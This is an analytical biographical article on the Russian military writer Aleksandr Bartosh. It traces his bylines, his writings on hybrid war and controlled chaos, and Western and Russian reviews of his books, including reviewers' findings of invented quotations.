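# Aleksandr Bartosh: career and writings on hybrid war

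## Posts, degrees and membership of the Academy of Military Sciences

Aleksandr Aleksandrovich Bartosh is a Russian military writer whose main subjects are NATO, hybrid war and colour revolutions. He is a candidate of military sciences, a degree roughly equal to a PhD, and a corresponding member of the Academy of Military Sciences, a non-governmental research organisation. According to an American reviewer, he served at Russia's mission to NATO in the 1990s.

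Hybrid war is conflict that combines military force with economic, informational, political and cyber pressure, usually without a declaration of war. A colour revolution, in Russian official and military usage, is a change of government through mass protest supposedly organised by foreign powers. Controlled chaos is the claim that a state can deliberately destabilise another and steer the disorder to its own ends. These terms are loaded, and Western writers widely use "hybrid war" for Russia's campaign against Ukraine from 2014 onwards. Russian experts hold that the West is waging such a war on Russia, as the Hungarian researcher Krisztián Jójárt notes in *A hibrid hadviselés orosz elméletének változása az ukrajnai tapasztalatok tükrében* (2019), an article on how the war in Ukraine changed Russian theory, and Bartosh shares their view.

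Foreign readers disagree about how important Bartosh is. Ray Finch (2019), in *NATO in Modern World Politics*, a review of Bartosh's book of the same title, ranks him among "the most prominent and prolific Russian military commentators". In the same year Jójárt wrote that Bartosh is not among the best-known Russian military thinkers but is one of the few who publish widely on hybrid war. The two judgements differ less than they appear to, because Finch is writing about commentators, many of whom write for newspapers, and Jójárt about theorists.

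### The Academy and its grades

The Academy of Military Sciences registered in 1994, and a presidential decree recognised it in 1995. General Makhmut Gareev, a former deputy chief of the Soviet General Staff, was its president until 2019. Its name can be confused with those of two state bodies, the Russian Academy of Sciences (the national academy) and the Military Academy of the General Staff (which trains senior officers). Bartosh's bylines list no affiliation with either state body.

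A corresponding member ranks below a full member. English texts sometimes call this grade "associate member", as Finch does, and Jójárt calls Bartosh simply a "member".

Who belongs to the Academy? The masthead of a Moscow journal gives some idea. *Дипломатическая служба* (2024), or "Diplomatic Service", appears with the assistance of the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, and several of its editors put an Academy of Military Sciences grade after their names. Vladimir Baranovsky, a historian at a civilian institute for world economics and international relations, is a full member. So is the editor-in-chief, Vladimir Vinokurov, who is also a historian by degree and a professor at the Diplomatic Academy. Ivan Surma, whose degree is in economics, has the Academy's title of professor. The Academy's own journal ranges as widely. In 2005 it carried an article on linguistic instability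 as a threat to state security, which Bartosh cites in *Невоенные угрозы ОДКБ*, or "Non-military threats to the CSTO". (The CSTO is the Collective Security Treaty Organisation, the military alliance that Russia leads among post-Soviet states.)

The Academy's members include historians and economists, so it cannot serve as a proxy for the General Staff, and membership alone is poor evidence that a writer has access to the people who plan Russia's wars. Bartosh's CSTO paper draws on two senior soldiers: Gareev, who addressed the Academy's conference in January 2014, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, who spoke at a conference in Moscow in February 2013. The paper cites a military weekly and a website, both open to anyone. An insider publishing openly would probably have cited the same texts, so the references are little evidence of whether Bartosh had such access.

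Ten years later, Bartosh (2024) complained in *Трансформация военных конфликтов современности и появление новых понятий*, a paper on the new vocabulary of military conflict, that the work of bringing hybrid war into Russia's strategic planning documents was still in an embryonic state. The one exception he allowed was the Foreign Policy Concept, which briefly mentions a "new" hybrid war against Russia but does not explain the term. He wanted the concept in the National Security Strategy, the Military Doctrine and the law on defence. Whatever contacts he may have, by the summer of 2024 the documents that matter most to the armed forces still did not include his central idea.

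Bartosh's membership places him among military thinkers who shared some of his ideas. In his 2014 address, Gareev, the Academy's president, described controlled chaos as a means of provoking unrest and bringing down governments from within, citing Libya and Syria as examples. Bartosh, a corresponding member, built much of the CSTO paper around the same idea. This overlap does not show that either man influenced the other, or that the General Staff was listening to Bartosh.

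### A career in bylines

The strongest evidence for Bartosh's posts is how he has signed his papers. He signed the CSTO paper as a corresponding member of the Academy and as director of the Information Centre on International Security at Moscow State Linguistic University, a civilian institution. The paper is undated, but one of its references was accessed on 29 January 2014, so he cannot have finished it before then. It discusses the unrest in Ukraine but does not mention Crimea, which Russia annexed that March. He therefore probably wrote it in early 2014, though the omission is not conclusive.

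It is unclear what the centre did. In the paper, Bartosh proposes that the CSTO open contact points at universities to inform students about the alliance and run seminars and youth forums. He does not link the proposal to his own job, though the job may have influenced it.

The degree appears in a later conference paper by Bartosh, *Стратегии публичной дипломатии в современном мире* ("Strategies of public diplomacy in the modern world"). The paper is also undated, but its most recent web references were accessed on 13 May 2017. He signed it as candidate of military sciences, docent, expert and corresponding member, and listed the Academy as his only institution. Candidate of sciences is the lower of Russia's two research degrees, below doctor of sciences. Docent is an academic title roughly equal to associate professor, normally earned through university teaching. "Expert" might refer to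 a role in the Academy, or it might be a general description of the kind that a writer without a salaried post puts on a conference form.

By the summer of 2024 Bartosh had another affiliation. The journal *Znanie. Ponimanie. Umenie* ("Knowledge. Understanding. Skill") received the vocabulary paper on 6 July. The paper's author note, in Russian and English, lists him as an expert/analyst in the Department of Strategic Analysis and Military-Political Research of the Moscow Institute of Sociological Research, with the same degree, title and Academy grade as before. He used the same description in 2025 for *Введение в философский анализ гибридной войны*, an introduction to the philosophical analysis of hybrid war.

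Between those two papers, Bartosh published an article on diplomacy and intelligence in an issue of *Дипломатическая служба* that went to press on 12 December 2024. He signed it as a corresponding member of the Academy and an expert of the League of Military Diplomats, without giving a degree or institute.

| Date | Source | Stated title |
|---|---|---|
| Not before 29 January 2014 | Bartosh, "Non-military threats to the CSTO" | Corresponding member, Academy of Military Sciences; director, Information Centre on International Security, Moscow State Linguistic University |
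| Not before 13 May 2017 | Bartosh, "Strategies of public diplomacy in the modern world" | Candidate of military sciences; docent; expert; corresponding member |
| July 2024 (received) | Bartosh, paper on the vocabulary of military conflict | Candidate of military sciences; docent; expert/analyst, Moscow Institute of Sociological Research; corresponding member |
| December 2024 | *Дипломатическая служба*, article on diplomacy and intelligence | Corresponding member; expert, League of Military Diplomats |
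| 2025 | Bartosh, introduction to the philosophical analysis of hybrid war | Candidate of military sciences; docent; expert/analyst, Moscow Institute of Sociological Research; corresponding member |

In the December 2024 entry, Bartosh left out a degree that he certainly held and an institute that he had named five months earlier and would name again the following year. He evidently chooses his titles to suit the publication, and he used his diplomatic title in a journal for diplomats. The missing degree in the CSTO paper is therefore not evidence that he earned it after 2014. The 2017 byline also doesn't establish that he had left the linguistic university by then, although that is the more natural reading.

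Only his Academy grade appears in all five bylines. He was already a corresponding member in 2014, when he was running the university centre, and was still one, rather than a full member, in 2025. The bylines do not show when the Academy admitted him, when he gave up the directorship, when he joined the institute, or whether his institute post is full-time.

### Brussels, teaching and awards

The main source for Bartosh's career before 2014 is Finch, an analyst at the US Army's Foreign Military Studies Office at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, whose review was published by the NATO Defense College in Rome in November 2019. According to Finch, Bartosh served "for several years in the 1990s" at Russia's Permanent Mission to NATO and has taught at several military academies. Finch also lists service awards, recognition from the Security Council and the High Command of the Russian Armed Forces, and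 a position as an expert of the Centre on Military-Diplomatic Analysis.

Finch cites no source for any of this. He may have taken it from an author note in the book he was reviewing, but that is a guess. His review is hostile, so he had little reason to inflate Bartosh's credentials, and he concedes at the outset that Bartosh "certainly knows his topic".

The NATO posting is the most interesting of these claims because it would mean that Bartosh had seen the alliance up close before he began to write against it. Finch is the only source for the posting; none of the five bylines mentions it. Finch places Bartosh at the Russian mission to NATO for several years in the 1990s, but the NATO–Russia Founding Act, which provided for a mission under an ambassador with a senior military representative and staff, dates only from May 1997. Either the posting came at the very end of the decade and perhaps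 ran beyond it, or Finch is using the mission's name loosely for earlier liaison work in Brussels.

Finch remarks that Bartosh rarely mentions his time there, "perhaps concerned" that people in today's Russia might see such an assignment as a sign of disloyalty. This explanation is conjecture, and Finch words it that way. The bylines are consistent with Bartosh rarely mentioning the assignment, but they don't support the explanation, since authors usually list their current posts and leave out those from twenty years ago. His December 2024 signature is, if anything, evidence against it, because he signed as an expert of the League of Military Diplomats, which someone anxious to hide a diplomatic past would be unlikely to do. But that was five years after the review, and he may have become less cautious by then.

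The Russian evidence gives some indirect support to Finch's account of Bartosh's teaching. His title of docent suggests that he taught in higher education, and since his degree is in military sciences, he might well have done so at a military academy. But Finch does not name the academies, and the bylines do not show where Bartosh earned the title. The only educational institution in the bylines is the linguistic university, where his stated post was director of an information centre.

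Finch is even vaguer about the awards, which he neither identifies nor dates. "Recognition" could mean anything from a decoration to a letter of thanks. If he is right, the awards would be better evidence of Bartosh's standing with the military leadership than his Academy grade is. But no byline confirms them, and an award for past service would not make Bartosh an adviser. Finch also leaves open how far Russian foreign and military policymakers share Bartosh's views.

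The Centre on Military-Diplomatic Analysis that Finch mentions is very probably the Centre for Military-Diplomatic Analysis and Assessments, headed by Vinokurov, the editor-in-chief of *Дипломатическая служба*. The journal does not list Bartosh among the centre's experts, but it does show a working connection between the two men. Vinokurov published Bartosh's article there in December 2024. In the article, Bartosh borrows Vinokurov's list of factors that push diplomats and intelligence officers to cooperate, and quotes his work on the art of both professions.

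Bartosh's tie to the League of Military Diplomats is better supported than anything in Finch's account, because it comes from his own byline in a Russian journal. The League's name suggests that its members have served as military attachés or in similar posts, and a former member of the mission in Brussels would fit in well. But Bartosh describes his role only as "expert", which does not necessarily mean he served as a military diplomat.

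Neither the bylines nor the accounts by Finch and Jójárt give Bartosh's military rank or branch of service. Finch writes that many Russian authors of this kind "share a Soviet military pedigree", but does not say where, or whether, Bartosh himself served before the 1990s. His degree in military sciences, his awards and his connection with the League make a career as an officer likely. The sources also omit the subject and date of his dissertation and the institution that awarded the degree, so it is unclear whether he was already working on NATO when he wrote it.

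## Articles, from NATO and non-military threats to hybrid war

Bartosh wrote about controlled chaos and NATO's public diplomacy (the alliance's efforts to shape opinion in other countries) before he turned to hybrid war. He does not explain the change in any of the papers discussed here, so it can be traced only through their order of publication.

### Controlled chaos and the CSTO

Bartosh's later list of his own works puts the CSTO paper in the first 2014 issue of *Armiya i obshchestvo* ("Army and Society"), which fits evidence in the paper itself. Bartosh opens the paper by contrasting aggressors of the industrial age, who tried to seize territory and wreck factories, with today's, who try to control how a people sees the world and so bring its state under outside management. He names the United States and NATO as the source of many such threats. He argues that the CSTO is badly placed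 to respond because it stays out of its members' internal politics, where the attack takes place.

The mechanism he describes is controlled chaos. Bartosh believes that Western strategists took chaos theory from physics and chemistry and applied it to societies. He cites the American writer Steven Mann, who in 1992 described political actors as producing "conflict energy" that upsets the status quo. He also cites Gene Sharp's list of 198 methods of non-violent action, which he calls subversive. In his account, an outside power spreads disorder through political administration, social and economic life, and culture and worldview. It also grooms people in the elite and the opposition to take over key posts. When a crisis breaks, those people speed up the collapse, and the state can fall without military force.

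Bartosh concedes that controlled chaos works only where a country already has serious internal conflicts, such as corruption and a widening income gap. He also criticises elites who move their money and families abroad. If the domestic causes are necessary, the foreign contribution could be small, and he offers no way to measure it.

His historical evidence for a foreign plan is poor. He traces the doctrine to a 1945 speech to Congress in which Allen Dulles, later the director of the CIA, supposedly promised to sow chaos in Russia and replace its values with false ones. The speech is apocryphal, and its wording comes from a character in a Soviet novel, Anatoly Ivanov's *Eternal Call*. Bartosh took it from the memoirs of a Soviet intelligence chief. He also quotes Dulles as Secretary of State in 1948, an office Allen Dulles never held.

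The pages on NATO are better supported, because they draw on the alliance's own public diplomacy strategy. Bartosh describes two channels, media coverage and direct contact with opinion-formers through seminars, briefings and visits. He thinks NATO concentrates on ruling circles in the Caucasus and Central Asia and often outdoes Russia there. He recommends that the CSTO follow NATO's example and build its own public diplomacy. He never uses the term "hybrid war" in the paper.

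### The new term

The term appeared in one of his titles within the year, when *Nezavisimoe Voennoe Obozrenie* (NVO) published his article on hybrid war in the strategy of the United States and NATO on 10 October 2014. In the list of his own works that Bartosh attached to a 2016 article, the first title containing the word "hybrid" dates from early 2015. But that list omits the NVO article and may omit others, so he may have used the term in a title before October 2014.

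Bartosh has written for both NVO and *Voennaya Mysl'* ("Military Thought"). NVO is the weekly military supplement of the newspaper *Nezavisimaya Gazeta*, and its readers include the general public, officers, analysts and foreign specialists on Russia. *Voennaya Mysl'* is the Defence Ministry's journal of military theory. It is read by officers and military academics and also appears in English. Bartosh's reference lists from 2016 and about 2017 include none of his own work from *Voennaya Mysl'*, so he probably began writing for it later.

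The table combines those two lists with the articles that foreign writers cite.

| Date | Outlet | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, no. 1 | *Armiya i obshchestvo* | Non-military threats to the CSTO |
| 2014, no. 1 | Journal of the Academy of Military Sciences | Controlled chaos in military security |
| 2014, no. 39 | Journal of Moscow State Linguistic University | Controlled chaos in culture and worldview |
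| 2014, no. 3 | *Дипломатическая служба* | Evolution of NATO's public diplomacy |
| 10 October 2014 | NVO | Hybrid war in US and NATO strategy |
| 2014, no. 6 | *Problemy natsional'noi strategii* | Adaptive use of force in colour revolutions |
| 2015, no. 1 | *Geopolitika i bezopasnost'* | Hybrid wars and "global criticality" |
| 2015, no. 3 | *Mezhdunarodnaya ekonomika* | Controlled chaos in the economy |
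| 2015, no. 4 | *Geopolitika i bezopasnost'* | Philosophy of hybrid war; comparison with colour revolution |
| 2016, no. 4 | *Natsional'naya bezopasnost'* | Strategies of information warfare |
| 2016, no. 6 | *Problemy natsional'noi strategii* | Hybrid methods in modern conflicts |
| 2 December 2016 | NVO | Hybrid threats in the Arctic |
| 16 October 2017 | *Natsional'naya Oborona* | Hybrid war as a new challenge to Russia's security |
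| 20 October 2017 | NVO | Russia in the age of hybrid wars |
| 9 March 2018 | NVO | "Russia Cannot Avoid Hybrid Wars" |
| 1 June 2018 | NVO | Hybrid war, from failure to victory |

American military writers had coined the term "hybrid war" with a different meaning. *Russian Hybrid (New Generation) Warfare in the Time of a Systemic Political-Military Transition* (Sokov, 2025) traces it to Frank Hoffman, who in 2007 described the mix of conventional weapons, guerrilla tactics, terrorism and crime that American troops faced in Iraq and Afghanistan. After 2014, Western writers broadened the term to cover almost everything Russia did abroad. Sokov writes that the Russian military informally adopted parts of the idea but not the name, which Bartosh did adopt. He may have picked up the term early because he read NATO documents closely, but this is only a plausible guess.

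Bartosh continued to publish on controlled chaos well into 2015, with separate articles on military security, culture and the economy. When he turned to hybrid war, he kept the same aggressor, the same goal of outside control and the same three spheres.

### Destruction and attrition

In *Strategies of information warfare* (2016), Bartosh fits his older subjects and the newer one into a single scheme. He takes the scheme's two basic categories from Aleksandr Svechin, a Soviet military theorist of the 1920s, who distinguished a strategy of destruction, which seeks a quick decisive blow, from a strategy of attrition, which wears the opponent down. Svechin thought the distinction held for politics, economics and even boxing, and Bartosh uses this remark to justify extending it to information war.

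Bartosh defines information war broadly, as acting on an opponent's information space to spread chaos in the three spheres. In the political sphere, the attacker demonises leaders, tries to influence the elite and the security services, and mounts cyberattacks on the systems that run the state and the army. In the socio-economic sphere, it attacks banks and defence firms, applies sanctions, and uses exercises and small conflicts near the border to provoke ruinous military spending. In the cultural sphere, it replaces a nation's values with false ones. Bartosh considers this sphere the most important and counts criticism of the Russian Orthodox Church among the attacks on it.

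Colour revolutions count as destruction because they are fast. The attacker first finds money, trains leaders and gains influence over the media. A trigger follows, such as a leak about corruption, an unjust verdict or a political murder. The organisers may also provoke the police into excessive force. A crowd gathers, people speaking in its name issue ultimatums, and a "battering-ram" blow brings down the government within a few weeks. Force is limited and used mostly in the capital and a few other large cities.

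Bartosh argues that large, fairly stable states can survive such a blow, so the West developed hybrid war to use against them. Hybrid war lasts much longer, uses a wider range of pressure and includes large-scale military preparations, so he classes it as attrition. He sees Russia as the obvious case, since its nuclear weapons make a direct attack unlikely for now.

The two strategies also work in sequence. During a hybrid war, the attacker monitors the target's remaining stability and, once it falls to a critical level, can switch to destruction by starting a colour revolution. Bartosh compares colour revolutions to toadstools that ripen in a field fertilised by hybrid war.

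The scheme keeps only part of Svechin's distinction. Bartosh quotes a dictionary definition of destruction as victory through the complete defeat of the enemy, including the annihilation of its armed forces and the ruin of its military-economic base, but he concedes that a colour revolution aims at neither. Only the difference in speed remains, and that depends on whether the preparation is counted. Bartosh writes that preparation can take decades, as he says it did in Ukraine between the early 1990s and the protests of 2004 and 2014. If those years are included, such a revolution is a form of attrition that ends quickly.

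It is also hard to see what evidence would count against the theory. Bartosh writes that manipulation is difficult to identify and that its sources and effects can be interpreted in more than one way. He treats this as an advantage the enemy exploits, but it is equally a reason to doubt that there is an enemy operation. To support the idea of a worldwide "evil design", he cites two conspiracy books, John Coleman's on the "Committee of 300" and Daniel Estulin's on the Bilderberg Club.

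Bartosh's distinction between colour revolution and hybrid war is most useful in his practical advice. He recommends an information "rapid reaction" capacity that can answer attacks quickly in a colour revolution, and a programme of medium- and long-term measures against hybrid war. A government could see the sense in preparing for both sudden and slow crises without accepting his account of who causes them.

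### A broad definition

In his paper on public diplomacy, from about 2017, Bartosh used a definition of hybrid war from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank. It describes an integrated campaign that uses military and non-military tools to achieve surprise, take the initiative and gain a psychological advantage. He found it fairly accurate but said the definitions he was using still needed serious scientific grounding.

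By 2025 Bartosh had his own definition of hybrid war. In his introduction to the philosophy of the subject, he defines it as a strategy that draws on conventional combat, irregular tactics, cyberattacks, psychological operations, economic pressure and diplomacy. The attacker seeks political results while using as few of its own regular troops as possible and keeping its involvement deniable. Bartosh now includes controlled chaos and colour revolutions, both subjects of his earlier work, among the tools of hybrid war. In 2016 he had treated the colour revolution mainly as a separate kind of conflict.

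Bartosh defines hybrid war so broadly that it is hard to name a serious dispute between states that he would have to leave out. He includes even the "hybrid accompaniment" of a large conventional war, meaning the cyberattacks and propaganda alongside the fighting. Sokov counts an operation as hybrid only if it includes some use of force and that force stays limited, which excludes both propaganda alone and Russia's full-scale war against Ukraine.

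### Four tasks for the armed forces

The NVO article of 9 March 2018 sets out what the armed forces should do about all this. Goble (2018), in *Russian Military Expert*, summarises it for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation. Bartosh endorses a complaint by a retired general, Leonid Ivashov, that Russia has no clear idea of what hybrid war is, no theory of it and no strategy against it. He wants a broader definition of war to become the basis of state strategy and of how Russia builds its forces. In Goble's account, he gives the military four tasks:

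1. Look beyond control of territory to control of the key institutions on it.
2. Be able to move forces, both geographically and by function, to the most vulnerable places.
3. Monitor the situation constantly, even when there is no apparent threat.
4. Train officers who can show that kind of flexibility in the field.

Bartosh had listed five very similar tasks in the public diplomacy paper a year or so earlier: fast reaction, control of the most important elements in each sphere, concentration of resources at the point of greatest threat, continuous intelligence, and good personnel. There he addressed them to the state as a whole and was more specific about where to apply them. He wrote that Ukraine should become the main factor determining Russian foreign policy in the medium term, ahead of relations with the United States and the European Union.

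Goble sees the 2018 article as part of a shift in Russian thinking from offensive to defensive uses of hybrid war. Russian theorists in general may have made that shift, but Bartosh had presented Russia and its allies as the target since the CSTO paper. Goble's other conclusion, which follows more directly, is that if hybrid war removes the line between war and peace, the armed forces acquire a role in both, and security policy at home and abroad becomes more military.

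### Whose experience?

Jójárt suspects that Bartosh drew on Russia's experience in Ukraine when writing about the West. Jójárt starts with the NVO article of June 2018, which discusses friction, Clausewitz's word for the accidents and confusion that make simple things hard in war. Bartosh thought there was more friction in hybrid war than in ordinary war because more kinds of participants are involved. The aggressor cannot fully control its proxies, who may obstruct a settlement for their own reasons, and a minor tactical event can change the course of the conflict.

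Jójárt finds matching events on the Russian side. Militia commanders in eastern Ukraine defied Moscow. In July 2014 a Buk missile launcher that Russia had sent to protect the militias from Ukrainian aircraft shot down a Malaysian airliner, and much heavier sanctions followed. He also cites Bartosh's statement in *Natsional'naya Oborona* in October 2017 that neither side in a hybrid war can expect the other to capitulate. Gerasimov, writing in 2013, before the war in Ukraine, had expected open force to secure the final success at the end. Russia took Crimea in under three weeks, while the war in the Donbas was then nearly five years old, which also fits the split between destruction and attrition.

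In the June 2018 article, Bartosh credits Russia's success in Crimea and Syria to a "nonlinear strategy", and he also describes hybrid war as nonlinear. Jójárt reads this as an implicit admission that Russia used the same form of war. The parallels show that the theory fits Russia's war, but they do not establish that the theory came from it. A Russian analyst could also have learned that proxies are unreliable by watching the armed groups that the West backed in Syria.

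### The five stages

The strongest evidence for Jójárt's suspicion is Bartosh's 2025 paper, published six years after Jójárt wrote. It first contrasts hybrid war with classical war. Classical war sets one state's army against another's, with a front line, a beginning and an end, and recognised legal rules. It aims to defeat armed forces and occupy territory, and information plays a supporting part. Hybrid war has many kinds of participant, including mercenaries, hackers and civilian activists, and it has no clear start or finish. Its main target is the population's will, and information is its central instrument. Much of it takes place in the grey zone of hostile action below the threshold of open war, where a state finds it hard to justify a military response.

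He then divides hybrid war into five stages:

1. **Covert preparation.** In peacetime the aggressor spreads propaganda, undermines trust in institutions, recruits agents of influence and scouts computer networks.
2. **Hidden destabilisation.** Soldiers without insignia enter the country, protests turn violent, and the aggressor's clients proclaim "people's republics".
3. **Open but denied aggression.** "Volunteers" and private military companies do the fighting with some help from disguised regular troops, while the aggressor's officials speak of a civil war.
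4. **Forced settlement.** An unstable truce freezes the conflict. The aggressor presses the victim to negotiate with puppet regimes, and it holds referendums and passes laws to justify annexation.
5. **Consolidation.** It absorbs the seized territory into its economy, legal system and armed forces, and waits for its opponents to tire and their sanctions coalition to fall apart.

Bartosh names Kosovo and the Western campaign against Serbia as examples of hybrid war. The details of his description match Russia's conduct in Ukraine from 2014 far better, including the unmarked soldiers, the "people's republics" and the hope that sanctions will collapse. He does not mention the resemblance. Jójárt's explanation for the earlier articles may apply here too. It is at least as likely that Bartosh took a Western description of Russian methods and removed Russia's name.

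He cautions that the model's stages can overlap, repeat or drop out, and that no state has an agreed division of this kind in its planning documents. He also says that a move from the third or fourth stage to conventional war is a sign that hybrid methods have failed. His main case is the war in Ukraine, which he presents as a Western hybrid campaign against Russia that grew into a large classical war fought "by others' hands". By his own rule, the Western campaign had then failed, but he does not draw this conclusion.

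A worse problem with that case is that Bartosh calls hybrid war the instrument of the militarily weaker side, then in the next paragraph illustrates it with the "consolidated West" acting against Russia. His own writings describe an America bent on global domination, with great military, financial and informational power, so the US-led alliance is hardly the weaker side. His 2016 article suggests a better explanation, that nuclear weapons deter the West from attacking directly. But that would make hybrid war a tool of states that face deterrence, weak or strong.

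Bartosh probably adopted the claim about weakness along with the borrowed term. Hoffman had insurgents in mind, and Jójárt traces the term back further, to William Nemeth's 2002 study of Chechen guerrillas fighting the Russian army. In both cases the hybrid fighter was the weaker side. Bartosh kept the claim even though the main hybrid fighter in his account was a superpower.

The philosophy adds less than the title suggests. Bartosh uses the laws of dialectics to argue that small hostile acts accumulate until they produce a sudden crisis, much as falling stability did in 2016. He advises governments to track minor incidents but gives no threshold at which they become dangerous. Some of the scholarship is careless. He credits Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari with the idea that hybrid war has a root-like structure without a centre, although both died in the 1990s, and he cites an article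 on digital warfare as the source.

### Drones and the transparent battlefield

That misplaced reference is to a 2025 article by Yury Baluyevsky, a former chief of the General Staff, and Ruslan Pukhov, a defence analyst. Bartosh also bases his discussion of new military technology on this article. Like Baluyevsky and Pukhov, he says that technical change is radically transforming classical war and that Russia must adapt urgently. He writes that the battlefield has become transparent, almost eliminating the "fog of war", and that drones, spacecraft and networked information systems will make it even more transparent. He considers combat spacecraft to be essentially drones, and reports that specialists now call "digital war" a revolution in military affairs.

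He adds little to this and does not connect it with his theory. Two pages later he names the fog of war as one of the main weapons of hybrid war. The two statements are compatible, since a drone can find a column of vehicles without revealing who sent it or who paid for a protest. But Bartosh does not make this argument, and drones reappear only in the third of his five stages, in a list of weapons that an aggressor might use sparingly while denying involvement. He mentions artificial intelligence only once, as one of the research fields that a philosophy of hybrid war should draw on.

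## Books, reviews and use by other writers

Bartosh published at least eight books between 2018 and 2025, almost all with Goryachaya Liniya–Telekom, a Moscow technical publisher. The books build on his articles.

| Title | Year | Pages | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Conflicts of the 21st Century* | 2018 | 281 | Hybrid war and colour revolution |
| *The Fog of Hybrid War* | 2019 | 322 | Uncertainty and risk in hybrid war |
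| *NATO in Modern World Politics* | 2019 | Over 350 | NATO's development, mainly since the Cold War |
| *Strategic Culture in the Conflicts of the 21st Century* | 2020 | 248 | How a country's history and traditions shape its approach to war |
| *Grey Zone: Theatre of Hybrid War* | 2021 | 308 | Where hybrid war takes place |
| *Questions of the Theory of Hybrid War* | By December 2022 | – | Theory |
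| *Global Hybrid War* | 2023 or 2024 | 544 | An alleged American campaign for world dominance |
| *Escalation of Hybrid War* | 2025 | 263 | How hybrid war can grow into conventional or nuclear war |

*Global Hybrid War* has two dates because the sources disagree. Bartosh's 2025 paper gives 2023, while Bazavluk and Kovalev's *Information Warfare in a Multipolar World* (2025) gives 2024. Excluding *Questions of the Theory*, Bartosh's books total more than 2,300 pages in eight years, some of it repetition.

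### Persson on the hybrid war books

*Russian thoughts on hybrid war and colour revolutions* (Persson, 2020) reviews *Conflicts* and *Fog* alongside a textbook by the Moscow historian Aleksandr Naumov. Gudrun Persson directs the Russian studies programme at the Swedish Defence Research Agency.

Bartosh sets out a matrix of the components of controlled chaos in *Conflicts* and one of the components of hybrid war in *Fog*. Persson found the two matrices almost identical and concluded that Bartosh treats controlled chaos and hybrid war as parts of the same phenomenon. Bartosh's articles already suggested that he had changed his main term more than his theory, and the matrices are more direct evidence of this.

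Bartosh admits that hybrid war has no agreed definition, but says that such wars exist and need study. He gives them three characteristics. They are non-linear and cover a country's whole territory, with no front or rear. They partly replace ordinary military means with asymmetrical ones. They are also undeclared, so the victim has trouble telling when the attack began. Persson remarks that Western readers will find this familiar.

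Bartosh cites Igor Panarin, a fellow member of the Academy of Military Sciences, who dates the hybrid war against Russia from a secret agreement of 1815 between France, Austria and Britain that supposedly set up a network of Russian freemasons to stage a coup. Bartosh thinks going back that far is an exaggeration, but he counts the Hungarian uprising of 1956, the events in Czechoslovakia in 1968 and the fall of the Soviet Union as Western hybrid war. He links the atomic bombing of Japan to the same line of thinking. He also names Leon Trotsky as a leading thinker on the destructive force of chaos, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the idea is American.

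Persson calls this way of thinking often illogical and incoherent. The main example is Bartosh's treatment of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. He lists RAND and the London institute Chatham House among the "leading centres of controlled chaos", yet he frequently uses RAND's reports as serious sources. Studying an opponent's publications is not contradictory in itself, but Bartosh evidently trusts RAND's reports when they are useful to him. Because he believes the West attacks through ideas, they ought to be among the first things he suspects.

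Bartosh also proposes a "counterstrategy" for Russia. Abroad, he wants it to create a common Eurasian security space with itself as the "consolidating civilization", and to seek agreements against hybrid war through the United Nations, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and the CSTO. At home, he wants it to improve its forecasting and planning, give people better access to reliable information, and strengthen their historical memory. He says state bodies should work with the media, non-governmental organisations, political parties and religious groups to keep the information environment stable. His most specific proposal is a military department within the Russian Academy of Sciences that would use modern technology to model wars as a social phenomenon.

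Some of this advice would be sensible for any government, but Bartosh offers no way to tell a colour revolution from a real protest. A state that followed his advice would coordinate the parties, media and religious groups through which its citizens might complain, while treating the complaints as a foreign attack.

Persson was disappointed that none of the three books directly addresses the role of the armed forces, though Bartosh had set out his views on the subject in his NVO article of March 2018.

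Persson does not think the books should be dismissed as conspiracy theory, because much of their content agrees with the Russian leadership's worldview. Bartosh tries to give existing policy a "scientific basis". If that is right, the books are better evidence of what the leadership already believed than of his influence on it.

### Finch on the NATO book

Finch thinks Bartosh may have intended *NATO in Modern World Politics* for students at military academies. Its eleven chapters run in broadly chronological order from the partnership of the early 1990s to the Brussels summit of 2018. Bartosh also reviews American security doctrine at length and describes what he calls NATO's "hybridization". The last chapter, on the prospects for relations between NATO and Russia, is four pages long.

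Finch summarizes Bartosh's argument in a few paragraphs. Bartosh claims that the West won the Cold War by drawing the Soviet Union into an expensive arms race, manipulating the oil price and corrupting elites in Eastern Europe and Moscow. In his account, the United States then turned NATO into an instrument of its global power, kept the European Union dependent on it, and only pretended to seek partnership with Russia. He says NATO's officials went along with the expansion partly because it gave them "prestigious and well-paying jobs". He concludes that Russia cannot negotiate productively until it has regained overwhelming military strength.

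The worst error that Finch found is an invented quotation. Bartosh quotes President Bill Clinton as saying in October 1997 that the United States put Boris Yeltsin in office for a second term and must now break Russia into small states through regional wars, as in Yugoslavia, and destroy its army and defence industry. He took the passage from another anti-American work, by Lieutenant General Valentin Pereverzev. Finch says that Clinton never said it, and that Bartosh could have checked because many of Clinton's presidential papers are online. Searching an incomplete archive could not prove that Clinton never said this, but it was up to Bartosh to support the quotation, and his only source was Pereverzev's book.

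He had made the same mistake with the Dulles speech in his CSTO paper. In both quotations, an American leader admits to the plan, which is the evidence Bartosh's theory most lacks.

Bartosh also makes smaller errors. He places NATO's 2014 summit in Scotland instead of Wales, although he reportedly worked at Russia's mission to the alliance. According to Finch's summary, he also believes that the Partnership for Peace, NATO's 1994 programme for countries outside the alliance, gave its members security guarantees if they came under threat, when it promised them only consultation. Finch does not point out this mistake, which is more serious than the one about the summit because the lack of a guarantee is a large part of why many of those countries later sought full membership.

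Finch notes that Bartosh says nothing about the Soviet Union's own failings, or about why former Warsaw Pact states might want to join NATO or be reluctant to move closer to Russia. Leaving out those states' motives makes enlargement look like something Washington did to Eastern Europe. In the CSTO paper, Bartosh had conceded that outside pressure works only on a country with serious internal conflicts, and he could have applied the same test to the Soviet Union.

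Both reviews appeared in the NATO Defense College's Russian Studies Series, and Finch had spent twenty years in the US Army, so a Russian reader might well suspect them of bias. Both reviewers state that they speak only for themselves, and Persson's country was not a NATO member at the time. Finch's tone is scornful and he calls the book Kremlin propaganda, but readers can check his specific findings against the book.

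### Russian reviewers

Bartosh had a much warmer reception in *Eurasian Integration*, a journal published by the North-West Institute of Management, part of a state academy that trains officials. Kudryavtsev, a doctor of military sciences, reviewed Bartosh's *Grey Zone* there in *Rhizome of Hybrid Operations*. Kudryavtsev teaches at the Military Academy of Communications, in a department that covers information analysis and foreign armies.

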